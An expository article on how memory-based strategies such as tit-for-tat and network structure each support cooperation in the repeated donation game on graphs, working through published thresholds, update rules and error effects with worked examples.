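# Memory and Conditional Strategies in Cooperation on Graphs: What Carries Over to Learning Agents

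## Cooperation on a graph and cooperation through repeated play

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when each individual's success depends on what the others do. Cooperation, which means giving up some of one's own payoff so that someone else benefits, has long been one of its central problems, because individuals who help tend to do worse than those who accept help and give none. Theorists have found several arrangements that reverse this. *Network reciprocity*, which needs no memory, arises when each individual interacts with only a few neighbours, so that cooperators interact mostly with other cooperators. *Direct reciprocity* arises when the same two individuals meet repeatedly and each remembers and responds to what the other did before.

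The best-known results about cooperation on networks assume individuals who always cooperate or always defect. People do not behave like that, and a learning algorithm need not, since it can treat each neighbour according to that neighbour's past behaviour. When such agents cooperate on a fixed, sparse network, the cause may be the network, their memory, or both.

### The donation game

Both theories use the *donation game*, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs the actor c and gives the partner b, where b > c > 0; defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. Two cooperators each earn b − c, two defectors each earn 0, and a lone cooperator earns −c while the partner earns b. Defecting saves c whatever the partner does, so in a single round two players who care only about their own payoffs both defect and earn 0, although each would earn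 b − c if both cooperated. The donation game is therefore a special case of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

An *unconditional strategy* either always cooperates (ALLC) or always defects (ALLD), whatever others have done. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) compares the payoffs of these two types in a population that contains only them and is *well mixed*, meaning that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. With i cooperators among N individuals, a cooperator earns on average b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c and a defector earns bi/(N − 1). The defector therefore earns c + b/(N − 1) more, however many cooperators there are. Selection removes the cooperators even though the population's average payoff, (b − c)i/N, is highest when everybody cooperates.

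### Clusters without memory: the b/c > k rule

On a graph, each individual occupies a node, and edges join individuals who play the game with each other. The *degree* k of a node is its number of neighbours. Every node has degree 2 on a cycle, and degree 4 on a square lattice where each individual plays its four nearest neighbours. A well-mixed population corresponds to the complete graph, in which every node neighbours every other. With unconditional strategies, a cooperator with i cooperators among its k neighbours earns bi − ck, and a defector with j cooperating neighbours earns bj.

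The *update rule* is a separate assumption about how strategies spread. Under *death-birth* updating, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty node with chances proportional to their fitness. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (2010) also gives the rule a social interpretation, in which a random individual reconsiders its strategy and adopts one of its neighbours' strategies with chances proportional to their fitness. Fitness here is a constant baseline plus the payoff from the game. Under *weak selection*, the payoff is small relative to the baseline, reflecting the idea that the game is only one of many things that affect success.

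The measure of a strategy's success is its *fixation probability*, the chance that the lineage of a single individual with that new strategy takes over the whole population. If payoffs made no difference, this probability would be 1/N, where N is the population size. By this measure, selection favours cooperation when a single cooperator placed at random among defectors has a fixation probability greater than 1/N.

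Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found a strikingly short condition for this. Under death-birth updating and weak selection, in a population much larger than k, a lone cooperator beats 1/N and a lone defector among cooperators falls short of it if

b/c > k.

Selection favours cooperation when the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, exceeds the number of neighbours, k. When a node is vacated, a neighbouring cooperator and a neighbouring defector compete to fill it. Offspring settle next to their parents, so players with the same strategy cluster. Under weak selection, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its k − 1 other neighbours than the defector has, which gives it an extra benefit of b. The cooperator also pays ck to help all k of its neighbours, while the defector pays nothing. The previous occupant of the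 empty node helped both or neither, so it doesn't affect the difference. The cooperator's lead is therefore b − ck, which is positive when b/c > k. With k = 4 and c = 1, the cooperator is one unit ahead if b = 5 and one unit behind if b = 3.

The same logic is simpler on a cycle, where the descendants of one cooperator always form a single unbroken arc. The arc can change only at its two ends, and it tends to grow if b/c > 2. On graphs of higher degree, a cluster usually breaks into many pieces. Ohtsuki and colleagues handled this with pair approximation, which tracks how often neighbours share a strategy and neglects larger patterns. They checked the result by simulating a million runs per setting on graphs of 100 and 500 nodes. The fit was good, and better at 500 nodes than at 100. It was worst on graphs whose nodes differ in degree, at an average degree of 10. The simulations also suggested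 that b/c > k is necessary but not quite sufficient in a finite population.

Later exact work accounts for that gap. Allen and Nowak (2014), in *Games on graphs*, prove that on a graph that looks the same from every node, the condition for a cooperator to have a higher fixation probability than a defector is

b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

For k = 4, this gives 4.26 with 100 individuals and 4.05 with 500, and the value approaches 4 as the population grows. If k is at least half the population size, no benefit is large enough.

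Their proof also shows that the rule b/c > k depends on how individuals update their strategies as well as on the graph. Under death-birth updating, a cooperator must earn more than individuals two steps away, since two competitors for the same empty node are two steps apart. Under birth-death updating, an individual first reproduces in proportion to fitness and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour, so a cooperator must earn more than its immediate neighbours. Because those neighbours receive the cooperator's help, selection never favours cooperation in the donation game, however sparse the graph (unless individuals can play against themselves). Under imitation updating, an individual may also keep its own strategy, which raises the threshold to b/c > k + 2 in large populations.

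The individuals in these models have no memory. A cooperator goes on helping a neighbour that has never helped it, and neighbours do not retaliate against a defector. Ohtsuki and colleagues stress that cooperation can evolve here without reputation or "strategic complexity". Cooperation also survived without memory in earlier lattice models. In *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation*, Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1994) let the highest-scoring player in each neighbourhood take over the cell at its centre, and found that pure cooperators and pure defectors coexisted indefinitely over a wide range of payoffs.

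### Repeated play and strategies with memory

Suppose the same two players can meet more than once. After each round they play another with probability w, the *continuation probability*, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), or two rounds at w = 0.5 and ten at w = 0.9. Ohtsuki and colleagues use w for the strength of selection, which is unrelated. Sun, Su and Wang (2025) write δ for the continuation probability in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*.

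Repetition allows *conditional strategies*, in which a player's next action depends on past actions. The most famous is *tit-for-tat* (TFT), which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last action. *Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats its last action if the outcome was good and changes it otherwise. In the donation game, the outcome is good if the partner cooperated.

Both are *memory-1* strategies, which depend only on the previous round. Such a strategy consists of a first move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. The table gives these probabilities for the standard examples, as LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) list them in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*. In each outcome's label, the first letter is the player's own last action and the second is the partner's, with C for cooperation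 and D for defection.

| Strategy | after CC | after CD | after DC | after DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ALLD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | x | 1 | x |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The unconditional strategies are in the same space, at the corners where all four numbers are equal. Strategies that ignore the player's own last action, such as tit-for-tat and its generous variant, are called *reactive-1*, so their first and third entries in the table are equal, as are their second and fourth. Sun and colleagues extend the scheme to memory-n and reactive-n strategies, which depend on the previous n rounds.

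These rules respond differently to mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first then retaliates in turn, and they alternate defections until another mistake occurs. Generous tit-for-tat ends this cycle by sometimes forgiving a defection, with a probability that Nowak gives as 1 − c/b, or two thirds when b is three times c. When one of two win-stay, lose-shift players defects by accident, the other switches to defection, while the first, having done well, keeps defecting. Both then do badly, so both switch back to cooperation. According to Nowak, tit-for-tat is good at starting cooperation among defectors, and win-stay, lose-shift is better at maintaining it.

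To see whether direct reciprocity can sustain cooperation at all, two strategies are enough, tit-for-tat and ALLD. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007), in *Direct reciprocity on graphs*, use this comparison, and the condition follows in a few lines. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round, so each earns (b − c)/(1 − w) over the whole encounter. A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player collects b once and nothing afterwards, and the tit-for-tat player loses c. Two defectors earn 0. In a large well-mixed population made up almost entirely of tit-for-tat players, a rare defector does worse than the residents if

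(b − c)/(1 − w) > b.

Multiplying out gives b − c > b − bw, which leaves bw > c, or

w > c/b.

For repeated play to sustain cooperation, the chance of meeting again, w, must exceed the cost-to-benefit ratio, c/b. Equivalently, b/c must exceed 1/w, which is about 1.11 at w = 0.9.

This condition protects tit-for-tat where it is already common but does not help it spread when rare, because a rare tit-for-tat player among defectors earns −c from nearly every partner while the defectors earn 0 from each other. ALLD is therefore stable as well. A fairer comparison with the graph rule uses the condition for a single tit-for-tat player in a finite well-mixed population to have a fixation probability above 1/N. For weak selection and a large population, this happens if tit-for-tat out-earns ALLD when it makes up one third of the population, which requires b/c > (3 − 2w)/w. At w = 0.9 the threshold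 is 1.33, still very low. At w = 0.1 it is 28, because players rarely meet again and tit-for-tat has few chances to reciprocate.

Direct and indirect reciprocity both make help depend on past conduct. In direct reciprocity, an agent responds to how its partner treated it, while in *indirect reciprocity*, which works through reputation, it responds to how its partner treated others. Suppose Bob has always helped Ann but has defected against Carol. If Ann plays tit-for-tat, she goes on helping Bob, but if she goes by reputation, she may stop. Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and reputation to money. The condition for indirect reciprocity is q > c/b, where q is the probability of knowing the other's reputation. It has the same form as the condition for direct reciprocity but requires different information. An agent can track its own dealings unaided, but it learns how its partner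 treated others only by watching or being told. On a graph, the kind of reciprocity available to an agent therefore depends on whether it observes only its own edges or its neighbours' other edges as well.

### One observation, two explanations

Suppose everybody on a large graph has k = 4 neighbours, every pair of neighbours plays another round with probability w = 0.9, and c = 1.

With b = 3, the ratio b/c is below k, so by the death-birth rule selection does not favour unconditional cooperators. Tit-for-tat still does well. Over an expected ten rounds, two tit-for-tat neighbours earn 20 each, while a defector earns 3 from a tit-for-tat neighbour. The ratio of 3 is also well above both thresholds for a well-mixed population, 1.11 and 1.33, and death-birth updating on a graph lowers these further. If cooperation spreads in this setting, clustering of unconditional cooperators cannot be the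 explanation, at least while the rule's assumptions hold.

When b rises to 5, the ratio exceeds 4, so unconditional cooperators succeed by clustering, and tit-for-tat succeeds by a wider margin than before. Both explanations predict cooperation, so observing it does not distinguish them. Without mistakes, tit-for-tat players whose neighbours all play tit-for-tat never defect, and their record matches that of a neighbourhood of ALLC players in every round. The strategies differ only in what they would do after a defection.

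On a fixed graph, it is hard to tell whether clustering or reciprocity explains cooperation. Fixed edges limit each individual to a few partners, which clustering needs, and bring the same pairs together repeatedly, which reciprocity needs. Ohtsuki and colleagues proposed testing their rule with people who would play a Prisoner's Dilemma once on a given network, which would have ruled out direct reciprocity. Many experiments have instead had subjects play repeatedly with the same neighbours. Della Rossa, Dercole and Di Meglio (2020), in *Direct Reciprocity and Model-Predictive Strategy Update Explain the Network Reciprocity*, note that the more recent of these, with b/c above k, found more cooperation on sparse networks than on complete ones. But where researchers examined how subjects chose, they found no sign that people copied their more successful neighbours. Subjects who cooperated were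 more likely to do so the more cooperation they had seen around them in the previous round.

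## Tit-for-tat against constant defection on a graph

To separate the effects of clustering and reciprocity, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007) built a model that contains both and in which either can be switched off. Individuals occupy a large graph on which everyone has k neighbours, and each pair of neighbours plays the repeated donation game with continuation probability w. Under weak selection, the accumulated payoffs determine how strategies spread. Setting w = 0 removes repetition, and letting k grow without limit removes the effect of the graph by making the population well mixed.

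Constant defection (ALLD) competes with a reciprocator, which can play either tit-for-tat or Grim. Grim cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects forever. If nobody makes mistakes, the two rules behave identically against each other and against ALLD. A reciprocator deals with each neighbour separately, so a defecting neighbour does not change how it treats the others. The model leaves out unconditional cooperators, which would do as well as reciprocators among reciprocators, and the longer-memory strategies that Sun and colleagues study.

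### One edge, four payoffs

The expected payoffs over a whole encounter, given in the previous section, form a table with four entries.

| | Partner is a reciprocator | Partner is a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator earns | (b − c)/(1 − w) | −c |
| Defector earns | b | 0 |

Memory affects the model only through the top-left entry, R = (b − c)/(1 − w). A population of reciprocators and defectors therefore behaves like a population of unconditional players in a one-shot game with an unusually high reward for mutual cooperation, and results for one-shot games on graphs apply to it directly.

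In a well-mixed population where reciprocators make up a share x, a reciprocator's lead over a defector, per partner, is

x(R − b) − (1 − x)c.

Without repetition, R − b equals −c, so the lead is −c for every x. With enough repetition, R exceeds b, and the lead rises with x from −c when reciprocators are rare to R − b when they are common.

### What the graph adds

On a graph, neighbours tend to share a strategy, so x no longer describes whom a player meets. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, worked out the correction for any game on a graph of degree 3 or more. The replicator equation is the standard description of a large well-mixed population, in which a strategy's share grows at a rate proportional to its payoff advantage over the average. Under weak selection, moving the population onto a graph leaves the equation's form intact and changes only the payoffs.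 For reciprocators and defectors, the graph adds a quantity H to the reciprocator's −c and subtracts H from the defector's b:

| | Partner is a reciprocator | Partner is a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator earns | R | −c + H |
| Defector earns | b − H | 0 |

The value of H depends on the update rule:

- death-birth: H = [(k + 1)R − b − c] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)]
- birth-death: H = (R − b − c) / (k − 2)

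A reciprocator gains H in a share 1 − x of its encounters, and a defector loses H in a share x of its own. Together these make exactly H, whatever x is, so the lead on a graph is

x(R − b) − (1 − x)c + H.

The graph's whole effect on this contest is a constant added to the reciprocators' lead.

Ohtsuki and Nowak used pair approximation to derive H, averaging over all possible neighbourhoods. Counting the neighbours of an average player gives the same result. Under weak selection, local clusters form quickly while the overall shares change slowly. If one of a player's k neighbours is already specified, k − 1 remain. Once the clusters have settled, on average (k − 2)x + 1 of these are reciprocators if the player is a reciprocator, and (k − 2)x if it is a defector. The difference is one neighbour for every x, as in the clustering argument for the b/c > k rule.

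Under birth-death updating, the contest is between a reciprocator and a defector who are neighbours. Their total payoffs are

- reciprocator: [(k − 2)x + 1]R − [(k − 2)(1 − x) + 1]c
- defector: [(k − 2)x + 1]b

Subtracting the defector's payoff from the reciprocator's and dividing by k − 2 gives x(R − b) − (1 − x)c, the reciprocator's lead in a well-mixed population, plus H = (R − b − c)/(k − 2). The R in H comes from the reciprocator's one extra partner of its own kind. The −b − c comes from the edge between the two contestants, where the reciprocator loses c and the defector gains b.

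Under death-birth updating, the contestants are two neighbours of a vacated node, so neither has been helping the other. The reciprocator keeps the advantage of its extra partner, worth R. What differs is the payoff each received from the previous occupant. If that was a reciprocator, which happens with probability [(k − 2)x + 1]/k, the contestants earned R and b from it, and otherwise they earned −c and 0. The reciprocator's total lead is then

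(k − 2)[x(R − b) − (1 − x)c] + R + {[(k − 2)x + 1](R − b) − [(k − 2)(1 − x) + 1]c}/k.

Collecting terms and dividing by (k − 2)(k + 1)/k gives the well-mixed lead plus the death-birth H. The division only rescales the speed of change.

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006) call the two parts of H *assortativeness*, the payoff players get from others with the same strategy, and *spite*, the payoffs that pass between strategies in direct competition. Birth-death updating weights them equally. Death-birth updating gives assortativeness k + 1 times the weight of spite, and imitation updating lies in between. Pairwise comparison, another common rule, gives the same H as birth-death updating. Under this rule, a random player compares payoffs with one random neighbour and is more likely to adopt that neighbour's strategy the more the neighbour's payoff exceeds its own.

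In the previous section's setting (k = 4, w = 0.9, b = 3, c = 1), R = 20. In a well-mixed population, a reciprocator's lead runs from −1 when reciprocators are rare to 17 when they are common. Death-birth updating on the graph adds H = 9.6, so the lead is always positive, running from 8.6 to 26.6. With a single round, R falls to 2 and H to 0.6, and the lead is −0.4 at every frequency, in line with the b/c > k rule.

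### Resisting invasion

A population of reciprocators is *evolutionarily stable* against defectors if a small fraction of defectors cannot spread in it. Setting x = 1 in the lead, the condition is R − b + H > 0. For death-birth updating, multiplying by (k + 1)(k − 2) and collecting terms gives

(k² − 1)R > (k² − k − 1)b + c.

Substituting (b − c)/(1 − w) for R and multiplying by 1 − w,

(k² − 1)(b − c) > (1 − w)[(k² − k − 1)b + c].

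Moving the b terms to the left and the c terms to the right leaves b[k + w(k² − k − 1)] > c(k² − w), or

b/c > (k² − w) / [k + w(k² − k − 1)].

For birth-death updating, the condition reduces to (k − 1)R − c > (k − 1)b, which compares a reciprocator next to a defector with that defector, who has one other defector beside it. The same steps give

b/c > (k − w) / [w(k − 1)].

Both formulas give the expected results at the limits. With one round, w = 0, the death-birth ratio is k²/k = k, the rule for unconditional cooperators. The birth-death ratio has a zero denominator, consistent with the result that birth-death updating never favours unconditional cooperators. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) later extended that result, under weak selection, to every starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors on such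 graphs. As w approaches 1, both ratios approach 1, so any b greater than c is enough. As k grows, both approach 1/w, the well-mixed condition.

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2008), in *Evolutionary stability on graphs*, tested the general stability conditions behind these formulas by simulation. They used random regular graphs of 10,000 nodes, with degrees from 3 to 6, and switched 100 random nodes to a rival strategy. They counted the rivals after five generations and averaged the counts over 10,000 runs per setting. The predictions agreed well with the simulations under selection weak enough for the theory to apply.

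These simulations tested the formula for H in general two-strategy games. They did not test whether strategies in real populations spread by anything like death-birth updating, and the update rule greatly affects the result. With k = 3 and w = 0.1, reciprocators resist invasion if b/c exceeds 2.54 under death-birth updating, 14.5 under birth-death updating, or 10 in a well-mixed population.

### Getting started

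Reciprocators can resist defectors more easily than they can displace them. A single reciprocator is *advantageous* if its fixation probability exceeds 1/N. Ohtsuki and Nowak apply the one-third condition from the previous section to the graph's altered payoffs, which gives R − b − 2c + 3H > 0. Reciprocators *dominate* defectors under a stricter condition, that they lead at every frequency. When they are very rare, their lead is H − c. In a well-mixed population H is zero, so reciprocators never dominate, however large b is.

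The table gives the critical ratios that Ohtsuki and Nowak calculated for graphs of degree 3 and 10.

| Criterion | w | Death-birth, k = 3 | Death-birth, k = 10 | Birth-death, k = 3 | Birth-death, k = 10 | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist invasion | 0.1 | 2.54 | 5.29 | 14.5 | 11 | 10 |
| | 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.83 | 2.5 | 2.11 | 2 |
| | 0.9 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Advantageous when single | 0.1 | 2.67 | 7.21 | 21.25 | 25.55 | 28 |
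| | 0.5 | 1.72 | 2.79 | 3.25 | 3.73 | 4 |
| | 0.9 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| Dominate | 0.1 | 2.74 | 9.02 | 28 | 91 | never |
| | 0.5 | 1.86 | 5.29 | 4 | 11 | never |
| | 0.9 | 1.15 | 1.83 | 1.33 | 2.11 | never |

Under death-birth updating with three neighbours, b/c must exceed 3 for a single reciprocator to be advantageous on the graph without memory. At w = 0.1, the threshold is 28 with memory alone and 2.67 with both, so the graph accounts for nearly all of the effect. At w = 0.9, the threshold is 1.33 with memory alone and 1.12 with both, so adding the graph lowers it by only about 0.2, while adding memory to the graph lowers it from 3 to 1.12. At w = 0.5 both matter, since neither alone brings the threshold below 3 and together they bring it to 1.72.

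Memory has a larger effect than graph structure when w exceeds 3/(k + 2), the value at which the well-mixed threshold, (3 − 2w)/w, equals k. With three neighbours this value is 0.6, or an average of 2.5 rounds per encounter, and with ten neighbours it is 0.25, or about 1.3 rounds. A few repeat meetings are therefore enough to make memory the larger effect on all but the sparsest graphs, at least if players remember perfectly.

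Ohtsuki and Nowak interpret a small w as frequent updating, where players revise their strategies after only a few interactions. On this interpretation, w depends on the number of rounds between revisions, so two neighbours who meet a hundred times are still in the low-w regime if they reconsider their strategies after every round or two.

An advantageous reciprocator has a fixation probability above the neutral 1/N, but under weak selection it stays close to 1/N, so in a large population most single reciprocators still die out. Domination matters more for long-run outcomes because it means that selection increases the share of reciprocators from any starting point. Under birth-death updating on a graph, a rare reciprocator has on average one reciprocating neighbour, from whom it earns R, and k − 1 defecting neighbours, to each of whom it loses c. The defector competing with it earns b. Reciprocators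 therefore dominate if R > b + (k − 1)c. Longer encounters raise R, but each extra neighbour adds a first-round loss, so the domination thresholds in the table increase steeply with k.

### Why birth-death updating cuts both ways

Under death-birth updating, every threshold in the table is below its well-mixed counterpart. Under birth-death updating, the threshold for reciprocators to resist invasion is higher on a graph than in a well-mixed population, but the threshold for a single reciprocator to spread is lower. At w = 0.1, reducing k from 10 to 3 raises the first threshold from 11 to 14.5 and lowers the second from 25.55 to 21.25.

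The sign of H explains both. Under birth-death updating, H is positive only if R > b + c, which is the same as b/c > (2 − w)/w. In a well-mixed population, the threshold for reciprocators to resist invasion is R = b, where H is −c/(k − 2), so the graph leaves them open to invasion. The threshold for a single reciprocator to be advantageous in a well-mixed population is R = b + 2c. H is +c/(k − 2) at that point, so the graph makes the single reciprocator advantageous. At w = 0.9, the b/c thresholds are 1.11 for stability, 1.22 for the change in the sign of H and 1.33 for a single reciprocator. Birth-death updating on a graph gives an added advantage to whichever strategy is *risk-dominant*, meaning the one that would win in a well-mixed population starting from equal shares.

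Defectors can spread on a graph even when two reciprocators earn more from each other than a defector earns from a reciprocator. With k = 3, w = 0.5, c = 1 and b = 2.2, a reciprocator earns R = 2.4 from another reciprocator and a defector earns 2.2 from a reciprocator, and defectors cannot invade a well-mixed population. On the graph, a reciprocator at the edge of a small cluster of defectors has two reciprocating partners and one defecting partner, and earns 2 × 2.4 − 1 = 3.8. The defector across that edge also has two reciprocating partners and one defecting partner, and earns 2 × 2.2 = 4.4. Under birth-death updating, the defector is more likely to reproduce than its neighbour, and the cluster grows. Reciprocators farther away earn 7.2, but their offspring only replace other reciprocators.

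Under death-birth updating, those distant reciprocators also compete. If the reciprocator at the edge dies, its two reciprocating neighbours, who earn 7.2 each, compete for the empty node with the defector, who earns 4.4. If the defector dies instead, the reciprocator at the edge earns 3.8 and the defector on the other side of the empty node earns 2.2. Reciprocators earn more in both contests, and the cluster of defectors shrinks. The critical ratio for stability here is 1.55, well below 2.2.

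This also means that a strategy can be invaded on a graph even when no single player would gain by abandoning it. At b = 2.2, a reciprocator that switched to ALLD on its own would replace three payoffs of 2.4 with three of 2.2. Defectors still spread under birth-death updating, because a defector also lowers the payoffs of the neighbours it competes with. In the 2008 paper, Ohtsuki and Nowak show that a strategy can also resist invasion on a graph even though any one player would gain by abandoning it. In these cases, an agent that adjusts to its own payoff would behave differently from one whose strategy spreads by competition with neighbours.

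### Mistakes that grow with the number of partners

The payoffs so far assume that players never make mistakes. Ohtsuki and Nowak also considered an indefinitely repeated game in which tit-for-tat players make the wrong move with probability s in each round, while defectors make no mistakes. In the long run, two tit-for-tat players spend equal time in mutual cooperation, mutual defection and each of the two kinds of one-sided exploitation, so each earns an average of (b − c)/2 per round. This happens for any positive s, however small, because strict tit-for-tat answers defection with defection. Against a defector, tit-for-tat cooperates by mistake in a fraction s of rounds, so it loses sc per round on average and the defector gains sb.

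Keeping track of more partners is harder, so Ohtsuki and Nowak let s increase with k:

s = k / [2(k + κ)].

The parameter κ is the number of partners at which s reaches 1/4. As k grows, s approaches 1/2, where tit-for-tat plays at random.

Without mistakes, tit-for-tat needs only b > c in an indefinitely repeated game, whatever the degree k. With κ = 5 and death-birth updating, a single tit-for-tat player is advantageous if b/c exceeds 1.50 with three neighbours, 3.98 with ten and 37.66 with a hundred. The corresponding thresholds under birth-death updating are 2.35, 6.45 and 60.41. Better memory lowers the death-birth thresholds to 1.07, 1.43 and 6.50 at κ = 50, but they still rise with k.

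Fewer neighbours lower these thresholds by reducing mistakes and by strengthening clustering. Setting H to zero while keeping the error rate separates the two effects. With κ = 5 and ten neighbours, s is 1/3 and the threshold without clustering is 7. With three neighbours, s falls to 0.19 and the threshold to 2.8, solely because players remember better. Clustering under death-birth updating lowers the threshold further, to 1.50. The earlier conclusion that the graph hardly matters at high w therefore depends on perfect memory. When players make mistakes, a sparse graph helps partly by making direct reciprocity work better, apart from any effect of clustering.

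The error model is deliberately harsh in using strict tit-for-tat, and a more forgiving rule would presumably lose less. The formula for s is also an assumption about how memory degrades, which Ohtsuki and Nowak do not fit to data.

### Lattices without weak selection

The results above assume weak selection. Nakamaru, Matsuda and Iwasa (1997), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in a Lattice-Structured Population*, studied tit-for-tat against ALLD on lattices under strong selection. They used a standard Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1, a lone defector 5 and a lone cooperator 0. A player's death rate depended on its total payoff, and a copy of a randomly chosen neighbour replaced each player that died. On their two-dimensional lattice, where each player has eight neighbours, a tit-for-tat player surrounded by other tit-for-tat players died at about 1/25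 the rate of a defector surrounded by defectors.

In a well-mixed population with these payoffs, tit-for-tat resists invasion if w exceeds 0.5, and rare tit-for-tat players never spread. On a ring, where each player has two neighbours, the outcome depends on the boundary between a run of tit-for-tat players and a run of defectors. Each player at the boundary has one neighbour of each kind. Apart from an amount common to both, the tit-for-tat player earns 3/(1 − w) and the defector earns 5 + 1/(1 − w), so tit-for-tat advances if 2/(1 − w) > 5, which means w > 0.6. The strength of selection changes how fast the boundary drifts but doesn't affect its direction. In the donation game, the same comparison shows that tit-for-tat advances if b/c > (2 − w)/w. Under birth-death updating, H changes sign when b/c equals (2 − w)/w.

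Simulations on a ring of 500 players, with starting shares of tit-for-tat from 10 to 90 per cent, confirmed this. From every starting share, defectors took over when w was below 0.6 and tit-for-tat took over when it was above 0.6. The ring raised the threshold for maintaining tit-for-tat from 0.5 to 0.6, but it also allowed tit-for-tat to invade. This matches the weak-selection result for birth-death updating.

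To find out why a lattice can hinder tit-for-tat, Nakamaru and colleagues then analysed a hypothetical process in which neighbours still fill each vacancy, but all players are reshuffled into random positions afterwards. This keeps local competition and removes clustering. On the ring, the threshold for tit-for-tat to resist invasion rose from 0.5 to 0.78, because a defector that lowers a neighbour's payoff hastens the neighbour's death and may take its place. Restoring the clusters lowered the threshold to 0.6 and allowed tit-for-tat to invade. The net effect of the lattice therefore depends on whether the harm to tit-for-tat from local competition outweighs the benefit from clustering.

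With eight neighbours, the results fell between those for the ring and those for the well-mixed population. Pair approximation predicted that defectors always win when w is below about 0.49, that tit-for-tat always wins above 0.77, and that the starting share decides the outcome in between. Simulations on a 100 × 100 lattice roughly agreed. At w = 0.6, tit-for-tat took over in all 50 runs when it began with 70 per cent of the population or more, and defectors took over when tit-for-tat began with half or less. Nakamaru and colleagues caution that the starting share should stop mattering on an infinite lattice, because some region will always contain a large enough cluster of either type, and the outcome then depends on how the boundaries between the types move.

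The numbers do not translate directly into the weak-selection formulas, since the payoffs, the strength of selection and the update rule all differ. Ohtsuki and Nowak nevertheless find qualitative agreement. Fewer neighbours and longer encounters help tit-for-tat in both models, and tit-for-tat can dominate defectors on a lattice but not in a well-mixed population. The update rule also matters under strong selection. Ohtsuki and Nowak report that the same group compared payoff-dependent death with payoff-dependent reproduction in 1998 and found that payoff-dependent reproduction, which corresponds to death-birth updating, favoured cooperation more.

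## Many memory strategies competing on a graph

A contest between tit-for-tat and constant defection (ALLD) leaves out unconditional cooperation (ALLC), the strategy most likely to undermine tit-for-tat. As long as nobody defects, ALLC and tit-for-tat earn the same, so selection favours neither. The share of ALLC players then changes only by chance, which biologists call *neutral drift*. The descendants of a single ALLC player replace a population of N tit-for-tat players with probability 1/N. Defectors can then exploit the ALLC population, unless b/c is high enough for clustering alone to sustain cooperation.

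Mistakes speed this up, because in an endless game they halve what two tit-for-tat players earn from each other. Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, calculate that with rare errors an ALLC player still earns b − c per round against tit-for-tat, because it keeps cooperating and so ends the retaliation. It also earns b − c against other ALLC players, so ALLC spreads through a population of tit-for-tat players by selection as well as by chance.

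### How much ALLC a population can carry

Take the earlier example again, with k = 4, w = 0.9, b = 3, c = 1 and no mistakes. Suppose that ALLC has drifted up to a share y of a population that otherwise plays tit-for-tat. Every resident earns 20 from each neighbour over a whole encounter. In a well-mixed population, a rare ALLD player earns 3 from each tit-for-tat player and 30 from each ALLC player, who keeps giving for ten rounds on average. ALLD invades if

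30y + 3(1 − y) > 20,

which means y > 0.63.

On the graph with death-birth updating, the correction H from the previous section lowers ALLD's payoffs. Against tit-for-tat, H is 9.6, as before. Against ALLC, the defector's gain of 30 and the cooperator's loss of 10 take the place of b and c in the formula, which gives H = (5 × 20 − 30 − 10)/10 = 6. ALLD's effective payoffs are then −6.6 and 24, and it invades if

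24y − 6.6(1 − y) > 20,

which means y > 0.87. With b = 5, ALLD cannot invade even a population made up entirely of ALLC players, as the b/c > k rule implies.

The wider margin on the graph prevents only a little over a quarter of the dangerous drifts. A neutral lineage that starts from one player reaches a share y with probability 1/(yN), so drift carries ALLC to 63 per cent in about 1.6/N of cases and to 87 per cent in about 1.15/N. The graph makes a bigger difference after defectors have taken over, because rare tit-for-tat players can then spread on the graph but not in the well-mixed population.

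### One number for the graph, one for the strategies

Three strategies are few compared with the number possible even with short memory. A deterministic reactive-1 rule consists of a first move and a fixed response to each of the partner's two possible previous actions, so there are eight such rules. A deterministic memory-1 rule consists of a first move and a fixed response to each of the four possible outcomes of the last round, so there are 32. Sun and colleagues let all the rules in such a family compete at once on any graph.

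Each individual in the model has one rule and plays a separate repeated donation game with each neighbour. Its payoff is the average over its neighbours, weighted by how often it meets each of them, so a well-connected individual doesn't earn more simply by playing more games. From time to time, a random individual reconsiders its rule. With a small probability it adopts a random rule from the family. Otherwise it copies a neighbour by death-birth updating, and the weight of the edge between them also affects which neighbour it copies.

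Sun and colleagues assume that exploration is rare, so a new rule either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives, and nearly all the time everybody uses the same rule. The long-run cooperation rate is the average of how often each rule cooperates with itself, weighted by the share of time that everybody uses it. If payoffs had no influence, this rate would be one half, because every rule in the family has a mirror image with cooperation and defection swapped. The critical ratio is the b/c above which weak selection raises the rate above one half. This criterion differs from the fixation probability of a single mutant. Just above the critical ratio, cooperation is only slightly more common than defection under weak selection.

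The critical ratio takes a strikingly simple form,

b/c > (Lτ + 1)/(τ + L).

The *network coefficient* τ is the critical ratio for unconditional strategies on the same graph, so it depends only on the graph. On a large graph of degree k, τ is close to k. The *indicator* L depends on the family of rules, the error rate and the continuation probability, but not on the graph. When games never end and nobody makes mistakes, L is 5 for deterministic reactive-1 rules and 529/239 (about 2.2) for deterministic memory-1 rules.

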